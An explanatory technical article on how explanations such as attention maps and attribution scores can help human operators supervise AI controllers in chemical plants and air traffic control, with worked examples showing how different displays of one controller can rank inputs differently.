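# Explaining AI controllers to the human operators of safety-critical systems

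## What does an operator need to know about an AI controller?

An AI controller is a learned system that chooses actions on a physical process, such as valve settings in a chemical plant or headings for aircraft in busy airspace. Some controllers carry out their actions, while others only recommend them. In either case, a trained operator supervises the process and can overrule the controller. An intervention is any act of stopping, correcting or replacing the controller's action. Engineers have built AI controllers, or similar decision aids, for air traffic control, ship navigation, process plants, power grids and road traffic, where a bad action can do harm within minutes and sometimes seconds.

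Explanations are supposed to help the operator with this job. An explanation here is information about why the controller acts as it does or what it will do next. It might be a coloured map, a sentence, a forecast or a table of alternatives. Which of these should be on the screen depends on what information the operator lacks when deciding, and on how much time remains.

### The control loop

Every automatic controller, learned or not, works in a loop. Sensors measure the process: a liquid level, a temperature, the position of a ship. The controller turns the measurements into an action, actuators such as valves or rudders apply it, the process responds, and the sensors measure again. The rule that turns measurements into actions is the policy. With o for the observation at time t and a for the action, engineers write

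a(t) = π(o(t))

where π is the policy. The next observation depends partly on the action and partly on disturbances that nobody controls, such as the weather.

In a conventional controller an engineer can read π off the page. The workhorse of the process industries is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which computes its output u from the error e, the gap between the target and the measured value:

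u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

A PID controller's output is the sum of three terms. The first responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. A constant sets the strength of each term. If a valve opens too far, an engineer can calculate each term and find which one caused it.

A learned policy cannot be read this way. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions that may hold thousands or millions of weights. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the valve opened, because hardly any single weight corresponds to something the engineer could name. Many AI controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises in an environment, often a simulator, receives positive or negative reward for the effects of its actions,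 and adjusts its parameters by trial and error. People write the reward but not the control rule, and the resulting policy can include moves that no operator has ever made.

### A learned controller in a chemical plant

Operators have seen such moves at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The plant has to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as it can. Conventional control could not do this when the weather changed, so operators set two key valves by hand.

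The replacement is a reinforcement-learning controller from the equipment supplier Yokogawa. Yokogawa's customer case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the stages of the project, which began in August 2020. The algorithm first learned on a simulated copy of the plant. It then proposed valve settings, which operators typed into the ordinary control system themselves. Finally, it moved the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operation resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and on 30 March 2023 Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of use (Yokogawa, 2023). The companies report no problems and 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control. They also call it the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on a survey of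 public material by the research firm IoT Analytics.

All of these figures come from the seller and its customer, and neither cites an independent audit. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they were not worried, since the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI and return to normal control. Yet one of them also recalled several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they were allowed to switch it off. The controller was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The operators noticed the odd behavior and could stop it, but they seem to have had no way to tell whether an unfamiliar move was good or bad. Neither company mentions a display of the controller's reasons, and the operators apparently grew comfortable by watching it work.

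That kind of comfort depends on the controller staying the same. The companies' accounts are hard to reconcile on this point. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, but the case study says a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the maintenance. The two may describe different shutdowns. Either way, an operator who has learned how a controller behaves by watching it needs to know when a new version has replaced it.

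### Who acts, and who can stop it

The Yokkaichi controller passed through two different ways of dividing the work, and there is a third between them.

- The AI recommends. The operator decides and carries out the action, and if the operator does nothing, nothing happens.
- The AI acts unless vetoed. It announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless the operator objects, so silence counts as consent.
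- The AI acts alone under supervision. It runs the process continuously, and the operator watches and steps in when something looks wrong.

How soon an operator needs an explanation depends on the operator's role. When the controller only recommends actions, the operator can take time to read the explanation, as long as the process can wait. When the controller will act unless the operator vetoes it, an explanation that arrives after the countdown is useless. When the operator supervises the controller, there may be no single decision to explain, only a stream of small adjustments, so the operator first needs some sign of which adjustment deserves attention.

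The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI in a similar but not identical way in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, covered by the aviation news outlet AIN (2024). At Level 1, the human makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3A, the system has full authority, and the human steps in only when needed. At Level 3B, there is no human operator, so in EASA's view nobody needs an explanation during operation.

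Aviation is moving cautiously up this scale. In Issue 02, EASA did not yet accept learned components at the assurance levels for the most critical functions, and it left reinforcement learning for a later edition. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 03 that covers both reinforcement learning and Level 3, with comments due by 12 August 2026.

### Why supervision is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that watching a machine that nearly always works is close to an impossible job. A designer who automates whatever can be automated leaves the operator with two tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either. The paper is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and it draws on earlier studies and plant experience rather than a new experiment.

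The first problem with taking over is lack of practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process fades too, and people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and calls for more skill than average.

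An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who control a process by hand keep continually updated predictions and partly made decisions about it in mind. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for the plant. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

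Monitoring also fails because people cannot stay attentive for long. Laboratory work on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone must then notice when the alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a log helps less than one might hope, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

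Human-factors researchers now call the combined effect the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation takes the operator out of active control, and the operator performs worse when the automation fails because they are out of practice and less aware of what the system is doing. If the controller rarely fails, the operator gets almost no practice at taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

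She points out that if a computer decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The most an operator can do is judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far to trust the operator's judgement of those decisions. The computers she described had rules that somebody had specified, whereas a learned policy has no written rule to check an action against, even afterwards.

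Bainbridge wrote that where operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if a less legible method would be more efficient. Most work on explanation is less demanding. It keeps the illegible controller and adds an explanation, so the operator has to judge whether the explanation is right as well as whether the action is. The extra checking can worsen performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid did so because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

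### What happens in an intervention

Bainbridge's tasks of monitoring, diagnosis and take-over break down into four steps, each with its own question. In an invented example that shows how the questions differ, the liquid level in a distillation column is a little low, and the AI controller has begun to close the steam valve much faster than any operator would.

To notice when something needs attention, the operator needs to see how much the controller is compensating as well as how well the process is doing. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend shows only when it is beyond control. If the column has a slow leak, a good controller will hold the level on target while the valves move gradually towards their limits, so a display of the level alone may not reveal the problem.

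*Diagnosing* means working out why the controller is moving the valve. The column may really be losing liquid. A sensor may be reading low, and the controller may be responding sensibly to a false number. Or the controller may be in conditions unlike those it trained on. The valve movement could look the same in each case, but the right response differs. Information about which measurements the controller is responding to would be most useful, if it is correct.

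To decide whether to take over, an operator needs to know what will probably happen if they do and if they don't. An operator may understand exactly why the controller is closing a valve and still not know whether the fluid level will recover before it leaves the permitted band. Operators also need to consider how rusty their own skills are, since taking over from even a mediocre controller can make matters worse.

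To take over from the controller, the operator has to know which command stops it, whether the valves will then hold their position or jump to another one, and whether the controller will act to reverse a manual correction.

All of this runs against a clock. If T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which correction no longer works, the operator succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

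Reading an explanation adds to the time an operator needs to respond. It is worthwhile if it shortens the other steps by more than the reading takes, or if it corrects a wrong decision while there is still time to act. For some processes, no explanation can help the operator respond in time. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended that it be automatic. Human intervention matters when the operator has time to act but the system cannot easily shut down. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a process may be too complex or expensive to halt whenever there is doubt.

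The steps do not always run in order. An operator may stop the controller first and diagnose the problem later, which is what the callers at Yokkaichi had in mind. That is often the safe choice, but an operator who does it habitually loses the controller's benefits. The opposite failing is overreliance, which means accepting the controller's action when it is wrong.

### Situation awareness and transparency

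Human-factors researchers commonly describe what an operator knows in terms of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley formally defined in 1988. It has three levels, each building on the one before: perception of the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension of what they mean for the operator's goals, and projection of what will happen next.

Researchers later applied the same three levels to the machine, in what they call the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. In this tradition transparency is the degree to which an interface shows the system's perceptions, reasoning and plans. The first level shows what the agent is doing and what it is trying to achieve, the second shows why, and the third shows what it expects to happen, ideally with some indication of uncertainty. For the invented case on the column, the two scales line up like this:

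| Level | What the operator knows about the process | What the interface shows about the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The level is 4 per cent below target and falling | It is closing the steam valve to raise the level |
| 2 | More liquid is boiling off than the feed replaces | It is responding to a rise in the supply of waste heat |
| 3 | The level will leave the permitted band in ten minutes | It predicts a return to target in six minutes, give or take two |

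Operators can learn from disagreements between the two columns. An operator who knows that the waste-heat supply has been steady all morning can see from the second row that the controller is responding to something that isn't real, probably because a sensor is faulty. If the display had shown only the first row, the operator would have seen a puzzling action and had nothing to check it against.

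Some critics consider the concept of situation awareness circular because investigators infer from an operator's bad response that the operator lost awareness, then use that loss to explain the response. This objection is weaker when experimenters measure awareness separately, for instance by asking people about the state of the process. But a well-informed operator can still choose badly or act too late, so a display that raises awareness scores may not improve interventions.

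Authors also use the word "transparency" differently. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, use it only for what a system is doing and how it works, and use "explainability" for why it did one thing and not another. By these definitions, a tool can have either without the other. A conflict detector that exposes its whole neural network is transparent, but no air traffic controller could use it. One that reports two flight paths converging at 30,000 feet in five minutes is explainable enough, even if its inner workings are hidden. The agent-transparency model includes "why" in transparency, so a finding about "transparency" in one study may concern what another would call explanation.

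### Explanations for operators and for everyone else

EASA lists several groups besides operators who want to know why a controller acted: developers, certification authorities, and the maintenance staff and safety investigators who look into what a system did in service. These groups want fine detail so that they can trace how inputs cause outputs, find the regions where the model performs poorly, uncover bias in the training data and reconstruct accidents. They can usually spend hours or weeks on this. Flight crew and air traffic controllers instead want help anticipating the system and understanding its actions while they work. EASA therefore separates development and post-operational explainability from operational explainability, and notes that details of a model's inner functioning may be very useful to a developer but incomprehensible to an end user.

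Its definition of explainability covers both kinds. Explainability is the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The timing requirement makes the definition useful for control, because an accurate account of a valve movement that arrives ten minutes late is no use to the operator, even if it may still help an investigator.

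According to EASA, the crew should receive information before an action if the outcome affects how they conduct the operation. For example, if an AI system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will fly differently. Longer-term, strategic information can come while the action is under way. When a situation is truly time-critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would let it come afterwards. EASA also counts what operators learn in training as "latent" explainability, since they use that knowledge to work out what the system is doing. This may be the only explanation available to an operator who has seconds to act.

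EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person who receives it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. It may include the goal of the action, the weight of each factor in the decision, the trade-offs between competing aims and the source of the data. More detail may improve understanding but takes effort to absorb, and EASA expects designers to balance the two. EASA does not measure an explanation's success by whether it increases trust. A warning that the system is malfunctioning, for example, should lower the operator's trust.

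What operators say they need fits this emphasis on timing. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers about an imagined AI that proposes how to keep two aircraft apart. All eight wanted explanations to help them write reports, and seven wanted them to justify decisions to a supervisor. They were less likely to want an explanation when the AI's advice matched their own assessment. This evidence is limited because the sample was small, the tool was hypothetical, and the controllers were not resolving a real conflict between aircraft when they described their needs. Still, they most consistently wanted explanations after the event. During the event, operators seem to need explanations mostly when they disagree with the AI, which is also when a misleading explanation could do the most damage.

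EASA asks designers to ensure that explanations are valid, but it states this objective in one sentence and gives no method for meeting it. It does describe how an applicant might meet its objectives on understandability, relevance, level of detail and timing, in places at some length.

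## How can a controller's attention be shown to an operator?

When a valve moves oddly, the operator first wants to know which measurements the controller is responding to. Some neural networks contain a step called attention, which gives each input a weight before adding the inputs together. These weights may provide this information, and engineers can display them as a bar chart or a coloured map. The display needs no second model to estimate the controller's reasons, because the controller itself uses the weights. Engineers still need to test separately whether the weights identify what drove an action, and the arithmetic alone gives some reason to doubt that they do.

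### How soft attention works

The common form is soft attention, in which every input receives some weight, however small. The calculation has five steps.

1. The network converts each input i into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The key is used for matching, and the value holds the content to pass on.
2. It computes another list, the query q, which represents the kind of information that is useful at the moment.
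3. It scores each input by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the products. A close match gives a high score. Many designs then divide by the square root of d, the length of the lists, so that long lists do not produce extreme scores.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which are all positive and add up to one.
5. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

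In symbols:

score(i) = q·k(i) / √d

w(i) = exp(score(i)) / Σj exp(score(j))

output = Σi w(i)·v(i)

Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values. The network learns to weight inputs in whatever way helps it do its task, without anyone specifying which inputs should count more.

A hypothetical controller opens a cooling valve based on three readings. At one moment, the temperature has a score of 2, the coolant flow 1 and the pressure 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights. In this very small controller, the weighted sum is the valve command, where 0 is shut and 1 is fully open.

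| Input | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 15% |
| Coolant flow | 1 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.367 | 81% |
| Pressure | 0 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 4% |

The command is about 0.45, so the valve opens a little less than halfway. A display of the weights would show temperature as by far the brightest input, but coolant flow supplies about 81 per cent of the command because its value is much larger. If the flow meter were faulty, an operator who trusted the display would check the thermometer first.

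Displaying the products instead of the weights solves the problem here because the controller has one attention step and nothing after it. In a real network, each value is a long list of numbers, and later layers can amplify some entries of the weighted sum and cancel others, so no simple column of shares exists.

The weights are also relative. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every weight unchanged. If an engineer removed the pressure input, the weight on temperature would rise from 0.67 to 0.73, even if the temperature stayed the same. Because the weights must add up to one, they cannot all be low, even when no reading calls for a response.

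### Attention inside a policy

Researchers developed attention displays for policies largely on Atari video games, where anyone can see what is on the screen. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that uses attention as a bottleneck. One network reduces each frame to a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key and a value. A second network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and chooses the action, issues four queries. Each query produces a map of 540 weights, one per cell, and a weighted sum of the cells' values. These four sums are the only information about the picture that reaches the second network, so a cell whose weight is near zero in all four maps adds almost nothing to the decision at that step. A cell does not correspond exactly to the pixels beneath it, because the first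 network has already mixed in neighbouring pixels and earlier frames.

Summing over the whole grid discards position, so Mott and colleagues attached a fixed location code to every cell. Each query has one part that matches content ("what") and another that matches location ("where"). The score is the sum of the two parts, so an engineer can calculate how much each contributed and colour the map accordingly. In the driving game Enduro, one query mostly tracked other cars by their content, while another stayed on the patch of road ahead of the player's car.

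In Space Invaders, the agent used location queries to keep attention weight on a spot on either side of its ship, and it dodged when a bullet entered one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires. On a still picture, a trip wire looks like heavy weight on empty space. An air traffic controller who saw a bright patch with no aircraft in it might reasonably suspect a fault, when the system was only monitoring that area for arrivals.

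Many reinforcement-learning agents have one output that chooses the action and another, the value estimate, that predicts how much reward is still to come. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) gave each output its own attention map. In the submarine game Seaquest, the action map marked the oxygen gauge when oxygen was low and the agent was about to surface. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value map covered the whole screen at the start and shrank as the player ate the cookies that earn points. Inverting the action map cut average scores by more than 90 per cent in all six games tested, so the network does depend on it. In principle, the two maps could show a plant operator that a controller is moving a valve because of coolant flow, while its forecast of trouble is based on a slowly filling tank.

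Itaya and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, a function that maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The invented cooling scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. All the inputs can then be bright or dim together, which suits a quiet shift better. But coolant flow is now 0.73 instead of the 0.24 it was under softmax, so an operator switching between the two displays would need to know about the change.

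Maps over pictures can also mark one object several times or in the wrong place, a defect that Pham and Cangelosi (2025) set out to correct in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*. Image networks usually scan a picture with overlapping windows, so an object in the overlap can produce several bright spots. Stretching the small grid of weights to the size of the screen then shifts those spots away from the object. In the published maps of Mott and colleagues' Space Invaders agent, Pham and Cangelosi found the weight on the enemies shifted up and to the left in one map and down and to the left in another. Such a shift is harmless in a game, but on a radar screen it could mark the wrong aircraft.

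Pham and Cangelosi's network, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, first processes the image in patches that do not overlap, so each attention weight belongs to one patch. It computes a single softmax map, multiplies the patches by their weights, and then applies the usual overlapping layers, which help the agent learn. Its scores were comparable with those of an ordinary image network that also had attention, but fell without the later layers. Pham and Cangelosi themselves judged the maps clear and accurate in all 57 games, and they note that no standard benchmark of interpretability exists. Their mask is also a looser constraint than the 2019 bottleneck, because the later layers still receive every patch in its original position, though scaled down.

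Operators in a control room mostly work with named measurements, not pictures. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, produced what they call attention maps over named features, such as the position and velocity of a simulated car. Despite the name, these are attributions, because the policy contains no such weights. After training has finished and the policy is fixed, a separate network learns a number g between 0 and 1 for each feature and builds a masked state:

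masked state = g × actual state + (1 − g) × baseline state

The method adjusts a mask, g, to be as small as possible while the policy still acts almost the same on the masked state as on the real one. Features that the policy needs keep a high g, and the others return to a baseline value. The method also groups states that share a mask and diagrams how the policy moves between the groups, so it describes the whole policy as well as single decisions. In the game Flappy Bird, it summarized play as 11 groups of states over 12 features.

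The result depends on the baseline, which Bekkemoen and Langseth set to the state at the start of an episode. In one group of states for the simulated car, both features had a g of about zero because the policy acted much as it does at the start. A zero means that the action is the same as at the baseline, even though the controller may still be using the input. If a plant took normal running as its baseline, the display would highlight nothing whenever the controller took its normal action, even if that action was based on a dozen readings.

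### Sensors, time steps and networks

Researchers have since extended attention from games to plant data, mainly in systems that monitor a process rather than control it. Plant data form a table, with a column for each sensor and a row for each moment. A neural network can apply attention across the columns, to weight the sensors, or down the rows, to weight moments in the recent past. It can also treat the sensors as nodes in a graph and compute a weight for the link between each pair.

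*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of faults and cyberattacks in industrial control systems that combines attention over time with attention between devices. For each device, the detector first weights the moments within a recent window. It gives no weight to moments after a reading, so it never explains that reading with data that had not yet arrived. It uses several sets of weights in parallel to detect patterns that repeat over different periods, such as days and weeks. A second stage then weights the links between devices. After an alarm, an analyst can inspect one graph of the attention over time and another of the relations between devices.

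Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, built a similar detector and compared its weights with the plant. They used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and kept 35 of its 52 variables. Their network learned to reconstruct normal readings, so that a large reconstruction error signals a fault. For each pair of sensors i and j it computes

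score(i,j) = a·LeakyReLU(W[v(i), v(j)])

where v(i) and v(j) are the recent histories of the two sensors joined into one list, W and a are learned numbers, and LeakyReLU is a simple function that shrinks negative inputs. This small learned function replaces the product of query and key. Softmax then turns each sensor's scores into a row of weights, which gives a 35-by-35 table that looks like a wiring diagram of the plant.

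To test whether attention weights reveal a plant's physical connections, Ammar Khodja and colleagues listed 22 pairs of variables known to be physically connected, such as reactor pressure and the purge valve. None of the ten strongest attention links was on the list, while plain correlation, a far simpler statistic, matched four in its top ten. Ten pairs picked at random would match fewer than one on average, so the strongest attention weights were no better than chance at identifying the connections. The fault detector still worked reasonably well. It averaged 0.77 at separating faulty periods from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

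Despite the mismatch, the weights may still accurately reflect the network's own calculation, since one sensor may help to reconstruct another without any pipe between them. But an operator will tend to read a bright link as a physical one and may look for the disturbance in the wrong part of the plant. Koistinen and colleagues cite the same warning from the developers of another detector, who say that weights learned purely from data need not correspond to physical or causal relations and may mislead in operation. The result comes from one design on one simulated plant, and a controller trained to maximize reward might learn different links than a detector trained to reconstruct readings. Still, the result is a good reason not to draw attention links over a plant diagram until someone has checked them.

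A display of weights over time could reveal that the network was relying on readings from an hour ago, which an operator would want to know if a technician had repaired a sensor since then. The simulated plant records a reading every three minutes, and the best detector in the study used the last 50, or two and a half hours. However, the detector computes its sensor weights and time weights separately, so they don't show how much weight it gave a particular sensor at a particular time. For example, it could give high weight to the reactor temperature and to the moment an hour ago without giving high weight to the reactor temperature an hour ago.

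### A display for air traffic

Air traffic researchers have built a display that is closer to an operator's screen. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a network on four months of surveillance data from the airspace around Incheon International Airport in South Korea. The network treats each aircraft's recent track as one input and computes attention between aircraft. An analyst selects an aircraft, which supplies the query, and the display colours every aircraft's track by the weight it receives, from blue for weak to yellow for strong. A second chart plots the weights over time.

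Chai and colleagues describe five minutes on the evening of 14 March 2023, when several aircraft were approaching the same runway from the west, south and east. At first, most of the selected aircraft's attention weight was on the aircraft ahead of it on the same arrival route. Little was on another aircraft that had entered from the west but seemed likely to land later. Then a human controller gave the western aircraft a shortcut that put it ahead in the landing order, and the weight on it rose sharply. When a different aircraft left the stream near the end, the weight on that aircraft fell to the lowest.

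These weights are easy to follow because the inputs are aircraft, which air traffic controllers already think about, and because the weights change when something happens that a controller would recognise. This makes the display plausible, but it is a single example that the developers chose. The network predicts where aircraft will go and does not control them, so its weights concern that prediction and not a person's reasons for choosing the shortcut. It also has no information about weather or flight procedures, which both affect such decisions. Chai and colleagues report no trial with air traffic controllers and leave open how the network's attention relates to a controller's own. They suggest experiments with people as a next step.

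*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) presents a sample episode in which an agent steers across a grid to a target without entering a no-fly zone. It explains the agent's actions with a saliency map and a breakdown of the agent's reward. Developers can build a saliency map from attention weights or from attributions computed outside the network, so an operator cannot tell from the name which of the two is on the screen.

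### Why two displays of one model can differ

The cooling controller had one set of weights. Most networks have many, because they run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side and stack them in layers. The radar model in *On the Feasibility of Image-Based Representations for Air Traffic Complexity Estimation* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates four aspects of how complex a traffic situation is, such as how densely packed the aircraft are and how fast they are converging. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a separate query for each of its four outputs, so a single radar picture yields 576 sets of weights over the image. An operator can't watch 576 maps, so the designer has to select or combine them. Kim and colleagues average the 12 heads of the final layer.

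Averaging can change the message. Suppose the cooling controller had a second head that put most of its weight on pressure:

| What the display shows | Temperature | Coolant flow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the first head | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weights of the second head | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Average of the two heads | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Share of the first head's output | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

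Each of the three inputs ranks first in at least one row, and every row correctly describes something inside the same controller at the same moment. The average gives the heads equal weight, but the output of the later layers may depend heavily on one head and very little on the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, Mott and colleagues found that one head clearly had more effect on the choice of action, while another had more effect on the value estimate. Averaging those heads would mix information about the current move with information about the longer-term outlook.

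The final layer is closest to the output, which is a reason to display it, but its labels are the least reliable. In the first layer, the item labelled "temperature" contains only the temperature. Each attention step then replaces it with a blend of items, so by the second layer it may also hold a good deal of information about flow and pressure. A large weight on "temperature" in the final layer is therefore a weight on that blend.

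Kim and colleagues use this blending deliberately. Radar pictures are mostly black, and if the final readout could draw on every patch, the empty ones would receive much of the weight. So they let all patches exchange information freely but allow the four output queries to draw only on patches that contain aircraft. Empty sky still affects the estimate, since the gap between two aircraft shows how far apart they are, but it is never highlighted. The patches are also coarse. An 11-by-11 grid covers 100 by 100 nautical miles, so each patch is about nine nautical miles across, and two aircraft close to each other can share one weight.

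The picture also depends on which query is chosen. The Incheon picture shows the traffic from the position of one aircraft, and selecting another would recolour the whole screen. Chai and colleagues propose averaging over all the aircraft in an area to give a general view, but this would hide the kind of change between two aircraft that their example shows.

The last step is to colour the map. If the software stretches the colour scale so that the largest weight is always yellow and the smallest always blue, weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 will look like a strong preference for one input. A fixed scale avoids this but may leave most of the map too dark to read when there are hundreds of patches. Some designers may prefer to blank out small weights. Mott and colleagues checked this in four games and found no loss of performance when they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero,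 but other controllers would need their own check.

An operator who learns what a normal attention map looks like is learning how the designer chose to display attention as well as how the controller usually attends to its inputs. If a software update switched the cooling display from the first head to the average across heads, pressure would become the brightest input, and the operator could not tell from the screen that the controller itself had not changed.

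## Do attention maps and attribution scores show what drove an action?

In the cooling example, temperature has the brightest bar on the attention display, but coolant flow contributes most to the valve command. To determine which reading drove the action, an engineer has to work out what the controller would have done if one of them had been different. The attention weights alone are not enough to determine this, because they describe only the calculation on the actual readings.

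An attribution score estimates how much an input affected the action. Engineers calculate a score for each input by probing the finished policy from outside, so the method also works for controllers without attention. The common methods use gradients, perturbation or Shapley values. Even when calculated correctly, they can rank the same inputs differently because each compares the action with a different alternative.

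### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the action changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. For a policy π and a list of current readings s, the score of input j is

g(j) = |∂π/∂s(j)|

The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives, so computing a gradient takes little more computation than running the controller once. Engineers first put the readings on a common scale, because otherwise a pressure in pascals would look far less influential than the same pressure in bar.

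The cooling controller's command is a weighted sum of the values, so its gradients with respect to those values are the attention weights, as long as the weights are held fixed. The display is therefore correct about the effect of small changes in the values, even though it was misleading about their shares of the command. A small change in temperature moves the valve more than an equal change in flow.

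In the real calculation, though, a new reading also changes the scores and therefore the weights. If temperature's score rises slightly, softmax reduces flow's weight and the command falls, at a rate of about 0.23 per unit of score. Whether a hotter reading opens or closes the valve depends on how the network turns the reading into a score and a value. An engineer who holds the weights fixed may get the opposite sign for temperature's effect on the command from one who lets them change.

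Gradients also show only how the action responds to very small changes in the current state. If high temperature has driven the valve fully open, a slightly lower temperature may leave it fully open. The gradient is then zero, even though temperature is the reason the valve is open.

### Perturbation

Perturbation makes a larger change. The engineer records the action, alters or removes one input, runs the policy again and takes the difference:

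effect(j) = π(s) − π(s without j)

A positive effect means the input raised the command. For images, researchers usually blur a small region. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) scores each region by half the squared distance between the policy's pre-softmax outputs for the original and blurred images. Repeating this across the image gives a saliency map.

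The effect of removing an input depends on how it is removed. Setting an input's value to zero in the cooling controller, while leaving the attention weights alone, lowers the command by 0.07 for temperature, 0.37 for flow and 0.02 for pressure. Masking the input before softmax instead makes the remaining weights grow. Masking temperature raises the weight on flow from 0.24 to 0.73 and raises the command by 0.70, from 0.45 to 1.15, though a real valve would stop at 1. Masking flow lowers the command by 0.34, and masking pressure raises it by 0.02.

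Setting values to zero ranks flow first, with temperature far behind. Masking ranks temperature first and reverses the sign of its score, because the main effect of the temperature reading is to reduce the attention weight on flow. Both results are valid. Zeroing shows how much of the present command came through each input, while masking shows what the controller would do without that input.

An operator who suspects a broken thermometer probably wants something closer to masking, and the most informative perturbation is one that imitates the suspected fault. Broken sensors seldom stop sending readings altogether. More often they stick at an old reading, drift or drop to the bottom of their range, and the controller may respond differently to each fault.

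### Shapley values

Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that work together. If two thermometers measure the same tank and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and both appear useless. Shapley values deal with this by removing inputs in every combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players and the command is the payoff:

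φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and f(S) is the command when only the inputs in S are present. The factorials weight the terms so that the result is the average change in the command when j is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time.

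The cooling controller's three inputs can be added in six orders. Suppose that inputs are removed by masking and that the valve stays shut when all three are masked. If temperature is added first, which happens in two of the six orders, the command rises from 0 to 0.10. If it is added after flow alone, the command drops from 1.50 to 0.48, and after pressure alone, from 0.20 to 0.11. If it is added last, also in two orders, the command drops from 1.15 to 0.45. Temperature's score is the average change over the six orders, −0.38. The same procedure gives 0.83 for flow and almost nothing for pressure, and the three scores add up to the command of 0.45. Much of the method's appeal comes from this additivity, because an engineer can present the scores as parts of the action.

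| Score | Temperature | Coolant flow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight (also the gradient with weights fixed) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Effect, value set to zero | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Effect, input masked | −0.70 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
| Shapley value, inputs masked | −0.38 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

With 35 sensors there are about 34 billion combinations, so practical software samples them or uses a shortcut. The best-known family of such methods is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), whose scores are estimates and can be wrong. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) makes this point about Kernel SHAP, a sampling version, and warns against treating it as the most faithful an explanation can be.

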